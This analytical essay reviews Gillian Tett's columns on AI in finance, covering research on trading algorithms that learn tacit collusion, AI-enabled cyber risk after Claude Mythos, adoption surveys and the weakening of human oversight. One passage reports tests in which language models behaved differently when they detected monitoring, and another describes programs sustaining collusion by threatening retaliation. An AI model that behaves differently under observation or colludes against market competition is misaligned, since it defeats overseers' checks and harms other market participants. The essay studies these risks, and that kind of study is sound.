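Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the programs' behaviour collusion. He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, whereas the Wharton paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" he asks. The press coverage gave him some cause for complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that the programs were forming "price-fixing cartels", but they only placed smaller orders and never set a price.

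Brown's objection is convincing for the programs that learned to trade cautiously. A human trader who becomes cautious after losing a fortune on a big bet has not conspired with anybody, even if rivals profit. Dou and colleagues concede that such caution may not count as collusion in the sense earlier researchers used. The objection is less convincing for the programs that punish. Each holds back because trading more would set off retaliation. The same threat deters members of a cartel from cheating, although the programs have no agreement.

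In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein argues that whether traders agreed to collude should perhaps matter less. Regulators asked for proof of communication or intent because they believed that people could hardly sustain collusion without communicating or intending to. If programs can sustain it without either, that reason no longer holds. He also describes a second study, in which programs with some ability to plan ahead pushed an asset's price above its true value and then sold to traders who were following the trend. This study is closer to Tett's concerns than the first, because the programs' strategy makes prices more volatile.

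It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a real market. Goldstein is confident that the results carry over because programs, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is true of a program that works from a table of numbers, but not of every AI system. Brunnermeier cites tests in which language models behaved differently when there were signs of monitoring, and a study by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models did. In the simulated market, adding speculators beyond the fourth reduced the extra profit, and real markets have far more than four. Goldstein acknowledges that no data show which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether the results hold in real markets.

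### Decisions that people cannot interpret

In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers a worse case, in which people cannot interpret an AI agent's decision rule "even in principle" because it does not correspond to any concepts they have. But the agent, trained on human writing, can predict people rather well. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". Normally, when one trader knows something that another does not, the second would understand it if told. With such an agent, O'Reilly's proposal would fail even if every regulator had the right training.

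Brunnermeier's main illustration is a game of Go from March 2016, in which the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake but that turned out to be very strong. As he says, the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out the logic. The example therefore supports the claim that people may understand an AI's decisions too late, which is already a serious problem in a market, but not the claim that they can never understand them. He presents a permanent lack of understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks.

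Since his scenario rules out explanation, most of his remedies concern authority and liability.

- **Separate markets.** Regulators would keep a slower venue for simple orders alongside the fast one that AI dominates, so that people could go on trading if the fast one failed. Without this fallback he considers a "kill switch" partly an illusion. Algorithms supply most of the liquidity, and shutting them off abruptly would remove hedges and set off demands for cash.
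- **Human approval.** A person would have to authorise trades above a certain size. This makes somebody liable, but it does not restore control if the person cannot understand the trade either. If approval is needed too often, people will wave everything through.
- **Liability for outcomes.** Where programs appear to collude, the law could look at the result instead of the intent and reverse the burden of proof.
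- **Harder retaliation.** Markets could hold auctions at intervals or at random times, so that programs could not quickly see who had broken ranks. Regulators could also require firms to use different types of AI.
- **Better-equipped supervisors.** No company would release an AI model or an AI-based financial product until the supervisor had a more capable model.

Liability for outcomes is the most direct reply to Brown because it makes intent irrelevant, but it would be difficult to apply. Dou and colleagues could tell that profits were 10 per cent too high because they had designed the market and calculated what competition would produce in it. In a real market nobody knows the competitive profit, and a trading firm's results can vary by more than 10 per cent through luck. The rule might also punish a firm whose program merely traded cautiously. Supervisors with better models than the industry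 would be very different from the ill-equipped regulators Tett describes.

### What regulators did

Gensler had the chance to act on his own warnings. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (July 2024 draft) report him as saying there was evidence that machines in high-frequency trading were starting to cooperate without human involvement. But the AI rule his commission proposed on 26 July 2023, three months after Tett's column, addressed a different issue.

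According to the SEC's press release (2023), the rule covered brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors. A firm would have had to determine whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of its clients' and, if so, remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. The rule might have applied, for example, to an app that nudged customers to trade more often because the broker earned money on each trade. It would not have stopped firms from relying on the same model, and it did not address programs that learn to hold back from competing with one another.

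The commissioners voted 3–2 to issue the proposal, as Powell (2023) reports in *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*. Under a new chair, Paul Atkins, the commission announced on 12 June 2025 that it was dropping the proposal and 13 others, according to *One Fell Swoop*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields. The SEC's official notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), dates the withdrawal to 17 June. It adds that the commission does not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal if it changed its mind. Oninvest's *Collusion of robots* reports that members of Congress have introduced a Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, and that two other American regulators are discussing new reporting and control rules with trading firms.

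In Britain, two older sets of rules bear on these questions, though neither was written for AI. The European trading rules known as MiFID II, which took effect in 2018 while Britain was still in the EU, require firms to develop trading algorithms in a way that avoids market abuse and disorderly markets. The Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, requires a bank to name the executive responsible for each main part of its business. Regulators can penalise that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, whether a trader or a program caused it. The regime identifies who is responsible inside the firm more clearly than American law does. But the penalty depends on a breach, and it is hard to see which rule a program breaks by placing a smaller order than it could have.

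## Cyberattack, actual use of AI and human judgement: the 2026 columns

In her May 2026 column, Tett is calmer about AI in finance than she was three years earlier, writing that it has so far brought neither "profit nirvana" nor the predicted doom. Tett (2023), in *Letting AI loose on finance opens a Pandora's box*, warned mainly of shared models and herding. In May 2026, citing the International Monetary Fund (IMF), she describes a cyberattack as the immediate threat. She now lists herding as one of the risks identified by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), along with reliance on a few cloud providers outside regulators' reach and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Her September column does not mention herding.

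Tett does not explain why cyberattack now comes first, but the likeliest reason is the news from the AI company Anthropic that spring.

### The Mythos meeting

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every big operating system and web browser. It gave about 40 companies access so they could start repairing their own systems. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks and Jay Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, to discuss what the model had revealed.

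An FT report from that month, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, describes how Mythos then dominated discussion at the IMF's spring meetings in Washington. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which had access, said the model showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Many European regulators and executives had not been able to test it, and one European banker thought it was "too early to know" how serious the threat was.

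Tests soon settled part of that banker's doubt. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports results from the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos passed 68.6 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4 per cent. Keeping one model away from attackers therefore gives defenders little extra time if a competitor can match it within weeks.

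### How an attack could become a crisis

A cyberattack has to hit many institutions together to threaten the whole financial system, and shared software makes this possible. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud services, payment networks and open-source code, so a flaw in one common component exists at all of them. Attackers used to need time and expertise to exploit such a flaw at each target. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI mainly adds speed and scale, because it lets attackers find a common weakness and use it against many institutions within a short period.

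If several banks then cannot make payments, the disruption spreads to firms that were not attacked. A solvent company waiting for a customer's money may be unable to pay its own suppliers. Ordinary technical failures have already interrupted payment systems. Adrian and colleagues cite outages in the euro area's payment system in February 2025 and the Bank of England's in 2023. The Logic's *AI-enabled hacks could wreak havoc on the financial system, international watchdog warns* adds the 2022 outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers, which took down the Interac payments network.

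None of those failures led to a bank run, which would require people to lose confidence as well as access. Britain's National Risk Register describes how one could happen, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). In its worst case, attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. Customers who no longer trust the balance shown in their account might all try to withdraw their money. After a flash crash, by contrast, prices can recover within minutes because everyone still knows who owns what.

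The argument resembles Tett's 2023 warning about a bug in a shared model, but it rests on fewer assumptions. Banks already depend on common software, so the argument holds however many AI models finance ends up relying on. A bank could be a victim even if it used no AI itself.

Aldasoro and colleagues give two economic reasons to expect weak defences. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every system all the time. Firms may also spend too little on finding flaws, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose finding a flaw costs 5 million, and leaving it in place would cost each of 100 banks 1 million. Together the banks would save 95 million by paying for the search, but none has a reason to pay for it alone. This is a good argument for joint searches organised by public authorities.

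However, defenders have also been fixing flaws, which they can do once the flaws are reported. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Reports of critical software flaws worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, although Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking. Martin reported that, as of 1 September, nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

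The IMF warning Tett mentions is probably a blog post by its officials from the same week. According to the Financial Times' *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*, they wrote that the new models "elevate cyber risk to a potential macro‑financial shock". Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, took the same view in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern about advanced AI, according to the FSB (2026), and asked governments to take steps towards the safe release of such models.

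Bailey also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. This advice assumes that some attacks will succeed. Adrian and colleagues similarly recommend dividing networks into sealed compartments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. Tett's column appeared more than three months before Bailey's letter, but the subject had dominated officials' discussions since April. She was therefore reporting an existing consensus, whereas she had written about credit derivatives before a consensus formed.

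### What financial firms do with AI

Tett cites a survey from the Judge Business School in Cambridge as evidence of how firms use AI. She says that she works at the university but "was not involved in this research". The survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), does not list her among its researchers. She could have mentioned that the report thanks her for supporting its launch event.

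The centre collected answers from 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. They were 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI and 130 regulators. Tett reports the main figures correctly, but several sound stronger in her column than in the survey.

She writes that 81 per cent of private-sector firms are "now using AI", a figure that includes the 41 per cent that were only running pilots. She also says half are "embracing" agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps with little supervision. The figure is 52 per cent, of which 29 percentage points are pilots. Her claim that regulators' adoption is half the industry's is true of advanced use, at 20 per cent against 40. If pilots are included, as they are in her 81 per cent figure for firms, regulators' adoption is 53 per cent.

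OpenAI was the leading supplier of base models, with 76 per cent of firms using it, ahead of Google with 57 and Anthropic with 35. The figures add up to well over 100 because many firms use more than one supplier. The three biggest cloud companies serve more than 80 per cent of the industry. Generative AI was almost as common as older machine learning (71 per cent of firms against 75). Gensler's estimate that most AI in finance is still of the older kind may nevertheless be right, because the survey counts every firm that uses a technology, however little.

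### Why Nvidia's survey looks so different

Tett contrasts the Cambridge results with a much rosier survey by Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI systems run on. Nvidia summarises the survey in *From Pilot to Profit*.

| | Cambridge | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 352 financial firms | More than 800 people in the industry |
| Using AI | 81%, including 41% only piloting | 65% "actively using" |
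| AI agents | 23% deployed, 29% piloting | 21% deployed, 42% using or assessing |
| Financial effect | 40% report higher profit, 43% no change | 89% say AI helps raise revenue and cut costs |

The two surveys nearly agree on how many firms have deployed AI agents, and Nvidia's figure for overall use is the lower one. They differ sharply only on money. Part of that gap may come from who answered, since only 65 per cent of Nvidia's respondents said their company was actively using AI, and the 89 per cent is presumably a share of those users only.

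The gap probably exists because few firms know how AI has affected their profits. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of firms and 76 per cent of large ones found the value of AI hard to measure, and 17 per cent of those asked about profit said they did not know. People who are unsure may agree that AI is "helping" but decline to say that it has raised profits. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in a flattering result. Banks spending their extra revenue on computing would not explain the gap, because Nvidia's respondents also said that AI was cutting costs, and higher revenue with lower costs means higher profit.

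Neither survey checked anyone's accounts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that enthusiasts were more likely to take part, and that people who champion AI inside a firm have reasons to report success. Its figure of 40 per cent could therefore be too high as well. The sample also leans towards small firms, and only 49 of the 352 have more than 5,000 employees. This is a serious limitation for questions about financial stability, because the collapse of a few giant banks would matter far more than that of a hundred start-ups.

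### What back-office use means for trading

Tett writes that firms overwhelmingly use AI for back-office functions, "with limited deployment elsewhere". Four of the five most common uses are back-office functions: automating routine processes (79 per cent, including pilots), displaying data (75), writing software (75) and managing data (69). But 74 per cent of firms use AI in customer support, 57 per cent to detect fraud and 54 per cent to judge credit risk. Its use in judging credit risk is relevant to her older argument about lenders that share a faulty model.

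Trading is much further behind. In the category "trading and portfolio intelligence", 24 per cent of firms were running pilots and 8 per cent had fully deployed AI. The category covers analysis for human traders as well as programs that trade by themselves, so fewer than 8 per cent may have let AI make trading decisions. This fits the Bank of England's 2025 finding that autonomous trading models were not yet widely used. A crash caused by a hundred funds running the same language model therefore looks like a future risk.

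However, the figure is a poor guide to how much trading AI influences. Many of the firms surveyed, such as payment companies and small lenders, hardly trade at all. Among a smaller group of about 255 firms in the survey, 48 per cent of those in advanced economies and 35 per cent of those in emerging ones used AI in trading and investment, again including pilots. A few firms can also make a large share of a market's trades, as high-frequency traders did in 2015. The use of AI in trading may also spread quickly. Nvidia's respondents named algorithmic trading among the uses that had paid off, and in the Cambridge survey, firms that used AI in trading reported higher profits more often than firms that used it for routine automation.

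Back-office use of AI also carries risks. Writing software is the industry's most mature use of AI, fully deployed at 42 per cent of firms. People cannot carefully read all the code these tools produce, so flaws may slip into the systems that attackers probe. The same survey result that makes Tett's earlier worry about trading less urgent therefore adds to her newer one about cyberattack.

The respondents seem to share her new order of priorities. Cyber and operational resilience worried 46 per cent of firms and 59 per cent of regulators, while only about a fifth of either group named herding. These figures are weak evidence of how dangerous herding is, since firms cannot detect it from their own trades.

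### People who can question the output

The May column opens with a New York financier and his summer 2025 interns, the first "true AI natives" he had seen. They were impressive until senior colleagues questioned them about their ideas, which turned out to be shallow. His firm offered fewer of them jobs and now looks for more humanities students and fewer graduates in science and technology. Tett builds on this story to make her main claim, that the winners in finance will be firms that find people who know AI well and can also spot its opportunities and risks.

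She calls the story "one tiny anecdote" and expects there are counter-examples. The financier doesn't compare the interns with those of earlier years, though senior bankers have presumably always found some interns shallow. He also doesn't report whether the humanities students did any better.

The surveys Tett cites show that AI has disappointed many firms, but not that a shortage of critical thinkers is the cause. In the Cambridge survey, 41 per cent of firms said a lack of AI specialists had held back their use of AI, and 40 per cent named poor or missing data. Hiring critical thinkers, such as philosophy graduates, is unlikely to solve either problem. The survey's best support for Tett is that 23 per cent of firms with higher profits from AI called their workforce highly prepared for it, compared with 6 per cent of firms that saw no change. But this may only mean that successful firms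 can afford more training. The Bretton Woods Committee agrees with her that adoption depends on training staff to evaluate AI output critically, but it offers this as advice and does not test it.

A more serious objection is that human review gets weaker as AI improves. Money and Banking warned in 2024 that once AI agents make and carry out financial decisions, people may no longer be able to step in quickly enough to protect the system. Greater reliability also makes reviewers less alert. An analyst who checks 100 outputs a day from a model that is wrong once in 100 will see about one error a day and stay alert. If a new model is wrong once in 10,000, she will see an error about every five months, and she will probably stop looking long before then.

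On an ordinary day the firm is still better off with the new model. If the analyst caught nine in ten of the old model's errors, one output in 1,000 was wrong after her check. With the new model it is one in 10,000 even if she catches none. But Danielsson warns of "wrong-way risk": people learn to trust AI from its performance in normal times, but it has little information about rare, extreme events. The model could make many mistakes in the same week of a crisis, when nobody is in the habit of checking.

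Firms seem to recognise the problem. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent worried about "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting", meaning that staff forget how to do a job by hand once a machine has taken it over. Bryan Zhang, the research centre's director, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) that risks such as cyber vulnerabilities are growing faster than people can oversee them. This loss of skill also complicates Tett's advice on recruitment. Young bankers have traditionally learned to recognise a bad analysis by producing many of their own, and an intern who has always used AI for that work may not learn to recognise one, whatever she studied.

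The objection refutes the idea that a person can check everything an AI system produces, but it is weaker against Tett's conclusion that "human strategy is crucial". People can still decide in advance which tasks to give an AI system, how much money it may risk and when to do without it. Those decisions take days or months, so speed is no obstacle, and they require the kind of scepticism she wants firms to hire for.

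### Officials with AI of their own

The September column is about what regulators can do about attacks and other risks that people are too slow to handle. A line under the Straits Times headline says officials are trying to "fight digital fire with fire". Tett (2026) opens the Arabic version, *كيف يمكننا مواجهة المخاطر المالية للذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who told her that AI is by far the most dangerous technology anyone has invented. He wants governments and technology companies to use AI to detect its malicious uses. Tett thinks diplomacy between the United States and China is necessary but slow, and she turns to a meeting held in Cambridge earlier that month.

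Tett discloses that she advises the initiative that hosted the meeting. Agustín Carstens, the former head of the BIS, and Ashley Alder, chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, convened it. It included what the organisers called the first global hackathon for an "agentic regulator", in which some 300 teams proposed AI agents to do supervisors' work. Some agents tracked capital flows, and others looked for fraud, security flaws or market misconduct.

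Tett takes three lessons from it. First, regulators cannot wait for new laws and must use their existing powers inventively. Second, this will be hard because, as Carstens points out, most of the financial threats from AI lie outside central banks' remit, including banks' heavy dependence on a few cloud companies. Third, regulators should build AI tools themselves, both to understand the technology and to improve their oversight.

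Her remaining lesson revises her 2023 position, when she treated AI's opacity as a central danger. She now reports that leading regulators are quietly giving up on full explanations of how models work. Instead, they monitor what models do, require safeguards such as an emergency stop, and want clear rules on who is legally liable. This is more practical than asking companies to explain systems they do not understand themselves. But Brunnermeier's doubts about kill switches also apply to the emergency stop.

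Other writers support the general idea. VoxEU's *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* argues that supervisors need their own AI and ways to intervene at machine speed. *When machines attack*, a BIS paper published in the same month of 2026 as the column, expects AI to help defenders find flaws and detect threats faster. Tett's evidence that officials can do this is weaker. A hackathon attracts enthusiasts, and nobody has tried out its prototypes in a crisis. In May she had called many regulators "even more Luddite" than the financiers, and the Cambridge survey suggests this is still true of most. About 46 per cent of regulators used no cloud computing, and only 18 per cent collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, so most could not say how concentrated that dependence was.

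Tett was struck that many of the most creative ideas came from countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India, Pakistan, Rwanda and Kenya. In the survey, only 10 per cent of regulators in emerging and developing economies made advanced use of AI, compared with 33 per cent in rich ones. Regulators in poorer countries may have good ideas but less money and fewer staff to put them into practice.

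Supervisors who adopt AI could also miss the same risks as the firms they oversee. OpenAI is the most common supplier of base models to both groups, and 48 per cent of regulators use it. If a bank's model assessed a risk wrongly, a supervisor's agent built on the same model might well do so too.
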